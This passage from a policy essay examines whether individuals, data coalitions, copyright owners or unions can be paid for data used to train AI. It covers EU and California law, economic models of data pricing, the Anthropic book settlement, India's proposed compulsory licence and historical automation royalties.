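Vincent and Hecht prefer to value the data of large groups and let each group decide how to share its money. With ten coalitions, leave-one-out would need only ten retraining experiments. A coalition of medical translators might show that a model became noticeably worse without their work, even if no single translator could. It could then pay its members equally or by experience. In the simulations, payments to a few large coalitions were fairly equal. But measuring the value of data doesn't oblige a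 company to pay for it. A coalition also has little bargaining power if the company can keep using its members' old work and doesn't need new work from them.

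## Would owning their data get people paid for it?

Most people would probably make very little money from owning their data. A company can learn much of what it wants to know about one person from other people's data, so each seller has little bargaining power. A large group that refused to sell could ask for more, but competition law may forbid independent sellers from agreeing on a price.

### What the law gives people now

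The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, lets people see what data a company holds about them, correct it, take some of it to another service and, in certain cases, make the company delete it. These rights give people control over their data but not ownership of it. Selling a car is final, but someone who accepts €50 for the use of their location history can withdraw consent the next day, because nobody can sign away their GDPR rights. Buyers pay less for something the seller can take back. Companies also often don't need consent, because they can rely on a "legitimate interest" in using the data, provided that people's rights don't outweigh it.

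The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers data from connected products such as cars, tractors and thermostats. Drivers can get their car's data free of charge and tell the manufacturer to send it to another company, such as an independent garage. The manufacturer may charge the garage a reasonable fee but owes the driver nothing. It needs a contract with the driver before it uses any non-personal data from the car, and in theory the driver could ask for money then. In practice, most people will accept the clause along with the rest of the terms. The Act also bars the largest platforms from paying users to hand over data that the users have obtained in this way.

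California comes closest to putting a price on personal data. Under its Consumer Privacy Act, residents can tell a business to delete their data or stop selling it. The business may, but doesn't have to, offer them money or a discount to let it collect, keep or sell the data. Residents must opt in to such an offer and can leave at any time. Any difference in price must be reasonably related to what the data is worth to the business. A shop that makes $20 a year from a customer's purchase history could justify a discount of about $20, but not $200. Since August 2026, the state's Delete Act has made it easier to refuse by requiring data brokers to act on deletion requests that residents send through a single website, but it doesn't give anyone a right to payment.

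Europe may soon make it easier to train AI on personal data without asking. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes called the Digital Omnibus. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) says the package would confirm that companies can develop AI on the basis of legitimate interest, and would allow some leftover sensitive data in training sets. Companies could refuse abusive requests for access to data, or charge for them. The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for a company that couldn't reasonably identify the person behind it.

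Member governments rejected the new definition in October 2026 but kept provisions to help AI training, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents their position as simplification, while Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) describes it as weaker data protection. The changes were still not law in late November, when a broad coalition urged legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights for the sake of simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

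For anyone hoping to be paid, the provision on legitimate interest matters more than the definition. When a company needs consent, people can ask for payment before they give it. If the company can rely on legitimate interest instead, it can use their data unless they object, so it has no reason to pay those who don't.

### Why one person's data sells for so little

Suppose knowing Ann's shopping habits is worth $10 to a company. Her neighbour Bob has a similar job and children of the same age, and his data already gives the company $8 of that value. Ann's data adds only $2, so the company won't pay her more than that. If Bob's habits are also worth $10 and Ann's data reveals just as much about him, he can't charge more than $2 either. The company then gets information worth $20 for at most $4.

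It may pay even less. Suppose Ann would want $6 to let a company know everything about her habits. If Bob sells his data and that takes away four-fifths of her privacy, she would accept $1.20 for the rest. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a platform that makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, so it can pay her just the $1.20. The price therefore reflects the privacy the seller has left to lose, and the platform keeps the rest of the gain.

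In one version of the model, two users each place a value of *v* on keeping the platform from learning anything about them. The correlation between them, *ρ*, is 0 if one person's data reveals nothing about the other, and 1 if what is true of one is always true of the other. When both sell their data, each receives *v*(2 − *ρ*²)² / 2(4 − *ρ*²). The table shows the result if *v* is $10 and the platform values the information just as highly.

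| Correlation | Price for each user's data | Total for both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5.00 | $10.00 |
| 0.5 | $4.08 | $8.17 |
| 0.9 | $2.22 | $4.44 |
| 1 | $1.67 | $3.33 |

One user selling alone would receive $5. At a correlation of 0.9, the platform pays less in total for two people's data than for one person's. Even at a correlation of 1, the price stays above zero because each person's data is an imperfect record, so a second record still adds information.

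Selling data at a low price isn't necessarily harmful. If both users value their privacy less than the platform values the information, the sale creates more value than it destroys, though most of that value goes to the platform. The harm comes when data from people who care little about privacy reveals information about people who care a lot. A woman who would never take a DNA test loses some of her genetic privacy when her brother takes one. She isn't paid, and her right to refuse a test doesn't protect her. Acemoglu and colleagues show that closing the market would be an improvement if such losses exceeded everything the willing sellers and the platform could gain. Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse.

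Ownership would not solve this either, since the brother would own his data and could sell it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about consent, and argues that the law would have to restrict what companies infer from data as well as what they collect. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest a trusted intermediary that would remove whatever one person's data reveals about others before passing the data on. They also find that a tax on data sales could help under some conditions.

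Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, study a company that buys shoppers' data and sells it to a business that uses it to set prices. The company has to pay each shopper only for the harm her own disclosure does to her, not for what other people's data reveals about her. The gap between the data's value and its price widens as more people take part.

Suppose a supermarket uses data from a million shoppers to raise its prices, which costs each of them $20 a year. If one shopper refuses to sell her data, the supermarket still learns almost as much and she still pays the higher prices, so she might as well accept one cent. If they all do, the shoppers together lose $20 million and receive $10,000. But one person's data can also help others. Bergemann and colleagues point out that a driver's location data helps other drivers avoid traffic, and in that case the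 data may sell for little while greatly benefiting the public.

Some companies do pay individuals for their data. The audience research firm Nielsen rewards people who let it track their browsing and purchases. It needs a steady panel and can't easily replace those people with other available data. An AI company that wants everyday conversation has many more substitutes for any one person's data.

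### If people could sell the same data many times

Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about ownership. They start from the fact that any number of companies can use the same data at once without using it up. Unlike a car, which only one person can drive at a time, the record of a single journey could help train every carmaker's software.

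Companies that own data have a reason to hoard it. *Consumers should own their data*, by Jones and Tonetti, gives the example of Tesla, which uses data from its customers' cars to develop self-driving technology and doesn't want to help its competitors. If the drivers owned the data, they could sell it to Waymo as well as Tesla, and both companies' cars would improve. The drivers would still hold some data back because they care about privacy.

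The model compares four ways of deciding how much data companies share. Its measure of welfare combines what people can consume with how much privacy they keep.

| Who decides | Data that other companies can use | Welfare, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| An ideal planner | 56% | 100% |
| Consumers | 49% | 99.5% |
| Companies | 13% | 92.5% |
| A government that bans data sales | 0% | 40% |

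Jones and Tonetti present these numbers as an illustration, not a forecast. They tried many other values for privacy costs and for companies' fear of losing business to rivals. Consumer ownership usually gave the better result, and where it didn't, the difference was tiny.

People get paid for their data in this model, but higher prices cancel out the payment. Data earns about 4.8% of national income, a figure that mostly follows from a "casual guess" that data accounts for no more than 5%. Companies know that customers can sell the data from each purchase, so they raise their prices by the same 4.8%. A household that would have spent $50,000 spends about $52,400 and gets about $2,400 back. The household still gains because companies with more data make better use of their workers, which leaves consumption about 10% higher than when companies own the data.

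The result also holds only if consumers cannot promise their data to a single company. Otherwise, a carmaker would offer buyers a discount, perhaps $500, for agreeing not to share their data with its rivals. Many would accept, and companies would hoard data again. Consumer ownership would therefore need a law against exclusive deals. The Data Act already allows some wider use without ownership, since a driver can send the car's data to another company.

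Jones and Tonetti make several other assumptions that favour a market. They assume that all companies benefit equally from data and that the intermediary that buys and resells it makes no profit. They also assume that no company uses data to charge some customers more than others, which is the main harm in Bergemann and colleagues' model, and that one household's sale doesn't reveal another's private information. The CGO's *Is data nonrivalrous* objects that the conclusions depend on how Jones and Tonetti define data and rivalry. Companies can all use the same data at once, but it may be worth less to each if they all have it. For example, a map of the best places to open a coffee shop loses much of its value once every chain has a copy.

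Jones and Tonetti give a good reason to share data more widely. They don't show that an ordinary person could negotiate a good price for it, because their model leaves out the kind of spillovers that weaken Ann's position.

### Does payment make privacy a luxury?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes data dividends because it considers privacy a right that nobody should have to sell. It expects payments of a few dollars a year, which would tempt mainly people who badly need the money and divide society into privacy "haves" and "have-nots". It compares these payments to AT&T's plan to take $5 to $10 off phone bills for customers who accepted more targeted advertising. A $10 monthly discount is worth 0.6% of a $20,000 annual income but only 0.06% of a $200,000 one, so a rich customer could refuse it much more easily.

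The market price of data may also have little to do with the harm its sale can cause. EFF reports that companies have sold lists of 1,000 people with conditions such as depression or anorexia for $79, or about eight cents a person. A person's location can cost less than a penny, but could put that person in danger if a violent former partner bought it. An essay published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, makes a similar objection to California's rules, which measure data by its value to the business. The essay compares paying people for misused data to giving customers a share of the money from a misleading advertisement, which doesn't make the advertisement honest and gives the company a reason to continue.

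Supporters of payment can reply that companies already collect this data and give people only free services in return, so refusing payment protects nobody if the collection continues. EFF wants to stop the collection with laws that require opt-in consent, limit how companies use data, let people sue and forbid companies to penalise anyone who refuses. But a company that needs consent will want to offer something for it, so the remaining disagreement is over whether adults should be free to accept.

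EFF's case is stronger because one person's data can reveal things about other people. If a poor person sells data that also reveals things about a richer neighbour, the neighbour loses some privacy without having agreed to the sale. So even rich people can't fully protect their privacy by refusing to sell.

The California Data Dividends Working Group shares the worry that poor people would have to sell their privacy to make ends meet. Partly for this reason, it proposes taxing companies to fund public goods, so that nobody would earn more by revealing more. This largely meets the objection, but only by giving up payments to individuals.

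A better compromise would be to forbid the most dangerous uses of data for everyone and allow payment for the rest. Employers can pay workers to use a saw only if it has a guard. In the same way, a law could ban the sale of people's medical histories but still let them accept money to record their voices for a speech model. The IAPP essay recommends a similar separation, in which privacy law would determine which uses are acceptable and other rules would cover the sharing of wealth.

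### What a data coalition could withhold

Lanier and Weyl proposed in 2018 that people bargain through organisations they called "mediators of individual data". These data coalitions would negotiate payment, set standards for the data and have a legal duty to act in their members' interests. A coalition for nurses, for example, might decide which companies could use its members' accounts of their work, collect the fees and divide them.

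Members of a data coalition would delegate negotiating and paperwork to it, but under EU law they couldn't permanently hand over their GDPR rights. The EU's Data Governance Act already recognises cooperatives that negotiate for their members before the members give permission for their data to be used. Because members can always leave, the coalition has to keep them satisfied and can't guarantee buyers that members' data will stay available.

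The coalition's power comes from withholding data. Ann and Bob could sell separately for at most $2 each, but if they acted together, the company would lose all $20 worth of information unless it reached a deal. If they split that value evenly with the company, they would get $5 each. But if Cal, who resembles them both, sold his data independently, and it revealed $8 worth of what the company wants to know about each of them, Ann and Bob could withhold only $4 worth. An even split would then give them $1 each.

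A coalition of ordinary shoppers would need to sign up nearly everyone, because the company could learn most of what it wanted to know from the data of people who stayed out. A few thousand people with a rare disease, or speakers of a language with little written material, might bargain much more successfully.

Members could withdraw consent, opt out of sales, request deletion or stop using a service on the same day. This would hurt a company more if its data goes out of date quickly. EFF cites the researcher Dipayan Ghosh, who argues that companies have to keep collecting data about people's behaviour because it loses value over time. A traffic app needs this morning's journeys, whereas a language model can keep using what it learned from old essays. The coalition may also struggle to use access requests as a bargaining tool in Europe, because the Digital Omnibus would let companies refuse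 requests they judged abusive. *Digitaler Omnibus* reports a trade union institute's warning that the package would weaken workers' data rights too.

### When bargaining together is price-fixing

American competition law generally forbids independent sellers to agree on prices. Unions that bargain for employees have an exemption, but most people who supply data to a technology company are not its employees. If a million of them agreed not to sell their data for less than $50, a court could treat the agreement as price-fixing.

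Even sellers with little power face this risk. In 1983, lawyers in Washington who represented poor defendants for low hourly fees refused to take new cases until the city paid more, and they won the increase. But they were in private practice, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that their boycott was illegal price-fixing. A data strike for higher payments would look quite similar.

A data coalition could argue that it sells a product no member could offer alone. In 1979 the Supreme Court refused to treat music organisations' blanket licences, which cover huge numbers of songs for one fee, as automatically illegal. No composer could have offered such a licence alone, and composers remained free to deal with buyers directly. A large pool of medical records is likewise a different product from one patient's file. Leaving coalition members free to sell directly would be the safest arrangement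 in court, but it would weaken the coalition in negotiations because a company could buy from members one at a time.

European competition law raises a similar problem. In 2022 the European Commission issued guidelines that protect some collective agreements by self-employed people who work alone. The guidelines cover agreements about working conditions, so they might help a freelance translator but would probably not help someone whose data comes from browsing the web.

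Congress could exempt data coalitions from antitrust law, as it did in 1922 for farmers' cooperatives, which can sell their members' crops together at a common price. A regulator could stop the coalitions from overcharging. Without one, a coalition that controlled most of the data in a small language could set a price that only the richest AI companies could pay.

Even with an exemption, companies would need a reason to negotiate. The California working group suggests giving them credit against its proposed data tax if they work with cooperatives. If a company owed $10 million in tax and received full credit for $4 million it paid to a cooperative, the deal would cost it nothing extra. The state would have $4 million less for public goods.

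Existing coalitions have done more to give members control than to pay them. Midata, a Swiss cooperative, lets people choose which research projects can use their health data but doesn't pay them. Driver's Seat, an American cooperative for drivers who work through apps, set out to sell traffic insights to cities and share the profits with its members. There is no well-documented case of a coalition winning regular payments for its members from a large AI or internet company. Writers and publishers who hold copyright are in a stronger position because they can sue a company that copies their work without permission.

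## Who is paid when AI companies license or settle for training material?

Most of the money that AI companies pay for training material goes to people and businesses that own copyrights or run websites. In the largest payout so far, the owners of each pirated book should get about $3,150, and an author with a current publisher will usually keep half. Reddit paid its users nothing when it licensed their posts to Google. India has proposed a law that would pay many more creators but has not set a rate.

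### Anthropic's settlement with authors

Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training AI on legally acquired books was fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. But Anthropic had also taken millions of books from pirate websites, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), and Alsup did not accept that as fair use. As a trial over the piracy approached, Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) calls it the largest known settlement of a US copyright case.

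Only 482,460 of the books qualified. According to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, Anthropic must have downloaded the book from one of two pirate libraries, and the book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number. It also had to have been registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. A novel published in 2012 would pass these registration tests if it was registered in 2016, but not if it was registered in 2018.

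Some authors missed out on payment because their publishers had promised to register their books but never did. Macmillan offered to pay its authors the money they lost this way. Foreign authors could also claim, but Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* notes that they are less likely to have registered their books in the US.

Owners claimed 91.3% of the eligible books, and the payment is the same for every book, regardless of sales. A judge gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026 and cut the lawyers' fees from the requested $187.5 million to about $102 million. The first instalment of $2,203.56 a book, about 70% of the total, was due in the week of 23 November. Because Anthropic listed on the stock market in mid-November, it had 30 days to pay in the rest.

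Under Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, the author and publisher of most books each get half unless one of them asks for a different split. According to Bloomberg Law's *Authors Detail Plan to Split Share of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Deal* (2025), the parties made this the default because nobody could review every contract. A novelist with a current publisher would receive about $1,575, and two co-authors would receive about $790 each. Self-published authors keep the full payment. Textbooks have no default split. TAA's *Macmillan Adjusts Anthropic Settlement Allocation to 50 Percent for Educational Works* reports that Macmillan moved to a 50% split for its educational works in October. A court-appointed official will settle any remaining disputes.

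Large publishers are paid for thousands of titles. Bloomsbury announced a first payment of £7.2 million ($9.3 million) from the Anthropic settlement (EconoTimes, *Bloomsbury Reports £7.2 Million First Receipt From Anthropic Settlement*, 2026). If Bloomsbury received half of the first instalment on each book, the payment covered about 8,400 books.

Some authors objected that $1.5 billion was too little, since the law allows damages of up to $150,000 a work. At that rate, Anthropic would have owed $72 billion. According to Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), the judge replied that such a large verdict might not have been upheld, and that $3,000 a work was four times the legal minimum. The settlement is still small for Anthropic, at about 0.1% of $1.5 trillion, the low end of the valuations reported before its listing.

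The settlement is not a licence, because authors gave up only their claims over copying before late August 2025. They can still sue over future training or over what Claude writes. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, and it told the court that none of them were in the training data of any model it had released commercially. If that is true, the settlement compensates authors for piracy rather than giving them a share of what AI earned from their books. Under Alsup's ruling, a company could have legally trained on all the books for the price of one copy of each.

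### Licensing deals with publishers and websites

AI companies sometimes pay for material even where a court might let them use it for free. A contract can give them articles from behind a paywall, a steady supply of new posts and protection from a lawsuit.

The terms of most deals are secret, so the known figures come from press reports and company accounts. OpenAI's 2024 deal with News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products. Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay The New York Times a reported $20 million to $25 million a year. Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, earned more than $75 million from AI deals in 2024.

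Writers' share of the money depends on their contracts. Newspapers usually own what their staff write, so journalists have no automatic claim to the money, though a union can negotiate one. Academics often sign their copyright over to a journal and earn no royalties. Book authors tend to have more say. In 2024 HarperCollins offered some of its nonfiction authors $2,500 a title, half of what an AI company would pay for a three-year licence, and included only books whose authors agreed.

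Forum users have done worst. Reddit told investors in 2024 that it had signed data licensing contracts worth $203 million over two to three years. Press reports valued its contract with Google at $60 million a year. Users own the copyright in their posts, but Reddit's terms let it license those posts to others without paying them. Reddit kept the money from the contracts, which it expected to total at least $66.4 million in 2024, or about 91 cents for each of the 73 million people who used the site daily. When it went public, Reddit let some active users buy shares at the offer price, and the price rose by almost half on the first day, but they had to use their own money.

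Users who object to a deal can do little about it. When Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2024, some users tried to delete or deface their answers. The site restored the answers and suspended accounts. Some platforms share the money with contributors. The picture library Shutterstock set up a fund to pay photographers and artists when it licenses their work for AI training.

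### How India would collect royalties

In 2025 India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) asked a committee to examine whether existing law could deal with the copyright issues AI raises. DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), the committee's working paper, recommends a compulsory licence for AI training. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan's AI Dividend also included such a licence, but it would have shared the money among all residents, while the committee's licence would pay copyright owners.

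A developer would first need lawful access to a work, for example by paying for a newspaper subscription. It could then train on the newspaper's articles without asking, and the newspaper could not refuse. The developer would owe nothing more until its AI product earned money, and then a fixed percentage of the product's gross global revenue every year. A government-appointed committee would set the percentage and review it every three years, and either side could challenge it in court.

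The money would go to a new nonprofit, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT). Its members would be copyright organisations, one for each type of work. Developers would tell CRCAT roughly what kinds of material they had used, and it would divide the royalties accordingly. Suppose the rate were 2%, the share of advertising revenue that Indian radio stations once had to pay for music. A developer with $10 billion in sales would owe $200 million. If text made up 60% of the protected material in its training data, writers and publishers would get $120 million.

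The copyright organisations would then pay everyone who had registered a work, including non-members. They could pay in proportion to the works registered or give more to works with high traffic, awards or a history of licensing, according to *AI Training and Copyright in India*, an analysis by the Indian law firm Intepat. A welfare fund would hold the share of any creative field with no organisation. If the field formed one within three years, it would receive the money. Otherwise, the fund would spend it on community projects.

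Companies that had already trained their models would also have to pay once the law took effect. The committee argued that newcomers would otherwise face a charge that established developers had avoided. It rejected an opt-out because small creators might not know about it or be able to tell whether companies were respecting it. Nasscom, India's technology industry group, dissented and asked for a right to train on lawfully accessed works unless their owners object.

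The proposal has stalled. Public consultation closed in February 2026, and the committee had promised a second paper, on works produced by AI, by then. In October that paper was months overdue and the committee had gone quiet, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

### Europe's search for a payment rule

EU law lets companies mine lawfully accessible works for data unless the owner opts out, though lawyers dispute whether this covers every step of AI training. The law gives owners who don't opt out no right to payment. Two studies for the European Parliament, both of which DPIIT cites, recommend changing this.

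One proposal, published in 2025, drafts a new article of EU law. Companies could train on lawfully accessible works but would have to pay. The amount would depend on how much they used, the kind of works and the commercial value of the resulting AI. Collecting societies chosen by each country would gather the money and pass it to rightsholders. Nobody could sign away the right to payment, so a publisher could not require an author to give it up in return for a contract. The draft still lets owners opt out with a machine-readable notice.

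The preferred option in the other study, which covers the economics, is a compulsory licence without an opt-out. The royalty would be set at the lowest level that keeps creators producing enough new work, and reviewed regularly. The rate would probably be modest, because the study predicts that consumers will receive most of the gains from AI, and the royalty is meant to avoid making AI much more expensive.

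In March 2026 the European Parliament passed a resolution calling for fair payment for creators whose work trains AI, but rejected a global licence for a flat fee. The resolution has no legal force, and only the European Commission can propose an EU law.

The US Copyright Office is also wary of compulsory licences, because government-set rates are hard to undo. It suggests extended collective licensing as a fallback, in which a collecting society negotiates a price for a whole category of works, including those of non-members, but any copyright owner can opt out. DPIIT's committee worried that such a society could hold out for a price only the biggest AI companies could afford.

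### Royalties compared with an equal dividend

| | Who qualifies | Is consent needed? | Administration | Contributions outside copyright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic settlement | Owners of listed books | Owners could leave and sue separately | Notices, claims, disputes and $102 million in legal fees | Nothing |
| Private deals | Whoever controls the rights or the website | Often only the publisher's or platform's | A negotiation for each deal | Any payment usually stays with the platform |
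| India's proposal | Owners who register works | No | A register, a rate committee and data reports | Nothing |
| European draft article | Rightsholders | No, but owners could opt out | Collecting societies in each country | Nothing |
| Equal dividend | Every resident | No | One standard payment | The same as everyone else |

Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. A nurse who posts an account of treating a burn owns the wording, but anyone can use the method. Ratings and clicks that teach an AI system which answers people prefer usually have no protection. The digital policy group Open Future considers this the main weakness of India's plan, and argues in *India proposes "One Nation One License One Payment"* (2025) that the problem extends well beyond copyright.

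Most forum posts are original enough for copyright protection, so in principle their writers could register them in India. But few people would fill in forms for 2,000 old posts that might earn a few cents each. An equal dividend would reach these people without forms, though a national dividend would leave out foreign writers.

Finding the people who should be paid is expensive. In the Anthropic case, the administrator sent notices to nearly 595,000 potential claimants, and the lawyers' fees came to about $230 for each claimed book. India's task would be much larger. Takshashila Institution's *Takshashila Policy Advisory* (2026) argues that CRCAT could not verify the identity and bank details of everyone behind billions of pieces of data. Paying only registered owners would make this manageable, but many of the poorest creators might never register. The welfare fund is meant to help some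 of them, but the Takshashila Institution cites an Indian labour welfare fund where officials had collected 52 billion rupees that they had not paid out.

Some creators want control more than money. Programmers often share their code on condition that anyone who builds on it shares the result. SFLC.in's *Comments on DPIIT Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)*, from an Indian digital rights group, objects that a compulsory licence doesn't account for such conditions. *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* raises a similar conflict with authors who have chosen to let anyone use their work for free. An equal dividend doesn't require creators' consent either, but it can be paid without changing copyright law, so they would keep whatever power to refuse they have now.

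### Small payments and small developers

If AI companies worldwide had sales of $500 billion a year, a 2% royalty would raise $10 billion. Divided among 10 million registered works, that would be $1,000 each, enough to matter to many writers, but divided among a billion works it would be only $10 each. The same money would give each of India's roughly 1.45 billion people about $7. Royalties can therefore make a real difference to creators only if relatively few works qualify, or if the scheme pays much more for some works than for others. Paying different amounts would require measuring what each work contributed, a problem the committee chose a flat rate to avoid.

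India could not expect to keep all of that $10 billion if other countries wanted royalties too. If 50 countries each charged 2% of global revenue, AI companies would owe all of their revenue. Countries could avoid this by charging only for sales within their own borders, or by agreeing to share a single charge.

A charge on revenue can also hurt small developers. A startup with sales of $1 million and costs of $950,000 would owe $20,000 at a 2% rate, or two-fifths of its profit. It would have to pay even if it were losing money. India's technology ministry suggested exempting companies with revenue below a set minimum. The committee refused, because small companies would owe little and would pay nothing before they had customers.

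The committee is right that private deals can be a bigger barrier. News Corp's contract averages about $50 million a year for one group's publications, more than most startups could pay. Established companies have already collected much of the data they need. A minimum revenue threshold would still be sensible, since it would cost creators little and save CRCAT from collecting tiny sums.

### Do companies have to pay at all?

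The strongest legal argument against royalties is that training may be lawful without them. In 2025 another California court accepted a fair use defence in a case that authors brought against Meta. But a Delaware court ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing research tool. Alsup's ruling on training applies only to the three authors who sued, so the question remains open even for the other authors in the settlement.

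Courts elsewhere are divided too. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics that its models had memorised and could reproduce. In 2026 the Delhi High Court was more favourable to OpenAI in a case brought by the news agency ANI. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) describes the ruling as the first Indian decision to consider whether training on copyrighted material is infringement. According to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, the judge thought that an injunction would harm ChatGPT's users and Indian AI development, and that needing licences from many sources would make language models uneconomic.

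That order is temporary, and Hindustan Times' *No news content for AI-training without licences* (2026) warns developers not to read too much into it. The judge's concern about many separate licences is a weak objection to India's proposal, which would replace them with a single licence. But each ruling in favour of AI companies gives them less reason to accept a royalty voluntarily.

Legislators can require payment even if courts find that current law does not. The DPIIT committee's main reason for requiring it is that AI products compete with the writers and artists whose work trained them. If those people earn too little to continue, AI companies will also have less new material to train on. This is a good argument for supporting news reporting or specialist writing that would otherwise disappear, but a weaker one for paying the estate of a dead novelist or forum users who were happy to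 write for nothing.

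## How have unions won a share of the gains from automation?

Unions have usually won a share of the gains from automation by threatening to stop production. From the 1940s onwards, unions of American musicians, coal miners and dockworkers got employers to pay a levy on records, coal and cargo, even though the workers held no copyright in what they made. In 2026, unions at two South Korean chipmakers secured bonuses expected to average about 500 million to 700 million won a worker, or roughly $350,000 to $500,000.

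In the typical American bargain, workers accepted machines and employers paid part of the savings into a fund. A levy on output suits this bargain better than a levy on wages. Suppose a machine lets a mine produce its usual 1,000 tons a day with 75 workers instead of 150. A levy of 30 cents a ton would still raise $300 a day, but a percentage of wages would raise only half as much as before.

### The musicians' recording ban

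By 1942, radio stations and jukeboxes were playing records where bands had once played live. James Petrillo, president of the American Federation of Musicians, ordered a ban on all recording from 1 August. Defrancesco puts the union's membership at about 136,000.

In February 1943 the musicians' union offered to return to work in exchange for a fixed royalty on each record, which it would distribute to unemployed musicians. *The silence was deafening*, by the union's New York branch, Local 802 AFM, calls this offer novel because it asked employers to share responsibility for unemployment caused by new technology. The record companies refused to pay into a fund that the union alone would control.

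Record companies could hold out for a while by reissuing old songs and recording singers with vocal groups instead of bands. Newer companies had no old songs, so they settled before the established ones, according to the University of Oregon's *World War II and the ASCAP and Musicians Strikes*. Decca signed in September 1943, and smaller companies soon accepted the same deal, at between a quarter of a cent and two cents a record, according to worldhistory.us. RCA and Columbia held out until November 1944. By then the government had begun to lift wartime limits on shellac, the material used to press records, and the two companies feared that Decca would take their customers.

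Motion Picture Herald (1944) reported that Petrillo estimated the fund would grow by $4 million a year. That was only about $29 per member, and the union spent the money on free public concerts instead of sending members cheques. According to Defrancesco, the fund was the country's largest employer of musicians for decades.

But the musicians who played on the records received none of the royalties, as Local 802 AFM's *Another take on James Petrillo* (2016) points out, and the 27-month strike had cost the strikers millions of dollars in wages. Petrillo alone controlled how the royalties were spent. In 1947 Congress restricted employers' payments to unions, and the next year the union and the companies moved the royalties into a trust with an independent trustee.

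The concerts created work but did not restore the jobs that records had replaced. The strike hastened the decline of the big bands, because singers became more popular while the bands couldn't record. Hollywood unions soon asked for similar fees, an early step towards the payments in today's film and television contracts.

### A royalty on every ton of coal

Coal miners won more money, but many lost their jobs as mines mechanized. During a national strike in 1946, President Truman's government seized the mines and agreed to a welfare fund financed by five cents on each ton of coal. The royalty continued after the owners got the mines back, and by 1952 it had reached 40 cents. John L. Lewis, the miners' leader, welcomed machines because he preferred fewer, well-paid miners to many poor ones.

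The fund paid retired miners $100 a month, covered medical care and built ten hospitals in Appalachia. The number of miners in the soft-coal industry fell from about 416,000 in 1950 to 169,000 in 1960. Machines caused part of the decline, but output also fell, from 516 million tons to 416 million, as railways and households switched to oil and gas. At 1950 productivity, the lower output would have required about 335,000 miners. Weaker demand therefore accounts for roughly a third of the lost jobs, and higher output per worker for the other two-thirds.

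Weaker demand also reduced the fund's income, and miners replaced by machines were among the first to lose the benefits that mechanised coal funded. In 1960 the fund withdrew medical cover from miners who had been out of work for more than a year, and in 1961 it cut the pension to $75. A miner generally needed 20 years of service to qualify for a pension, so someone who lost his job after 15 could get no pension.

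### Dockworkers on two coasts

Dockworkers on the US West Coast made a deal with employers before most cargo moved in containers. Under the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of October 1960, employers could use smaller gangs, lift heavier loads and stop paying men to handle the same cargo twice. In return, employers promised $29 million over five and a half years. Fully registered dockworkers could not lose their jobs to machines, and they were guaranteed pay for 35 hours a week if machines reduced their work. Those who retired at 65 after 25 years of service received $7,920.

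Cargo grew quickly, partly because of the Vietnam War, so the fund never had to pay the wage guarantee. In 1966 the A men shared the unspent money, about $1,200 each. Employers probably gained more from this deal than the workers did, because their payment was fixed while their savings grew with trade. Disputes over container work contributed to a strike in 1971 and 1972 that lasted more than 130 days. Over two decades, the number of registered dockworkers fell from roughly 15,000 to 10,000.

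East-coast dockworkers chose a charge that would grow with trade, and an arbitration award in 1960 set these container royalties at up to $1 a ton. By 2012 the charge was nearly $5 a ton, and employers said eligible workers received an average of about $15,500 a year. Dockworkers in New York also won a guaranteed income, which eventually covered a full year's hours even if they had no work. But the number of dockworkers in the port fell from more than 30,000 in the 1950s to fewer than 4,000 by the early 2000s.

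The union's current contract followed a three-day strike in October 2024 and runs until September 2030. It raises pay by about 62% over six years and bans fully automated equipment. Employers can introduce semi-automated equipment under agreed conditions, and must add a worker for each new crane of certain types. While container royalties compensate workers for jobs lost to machines, these newer terms keep some of the jobs, which is better for future dockworkers but leaves smaller savings to share.

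### Why employers paid, and who got nothing

Employers couldn't move a coal seam or a harbour, and they lost money every day the union kept it closed. Both sides could count the tons, so it was hard to cheat on the levy. Record companies were more mobile, but for two years they could not easily replace the country's unionised musicians.

This kind of pressure is much harder to put on an AI company. If its office staff went on strike, its models would keep answering customers, at least for a while. Customer service workers whose jobs a model replaces usually work for another company, so they can't stop the model either. And unlike a mine owner, who can't change the weight of a ton, an AI company could change how it counts tokens.

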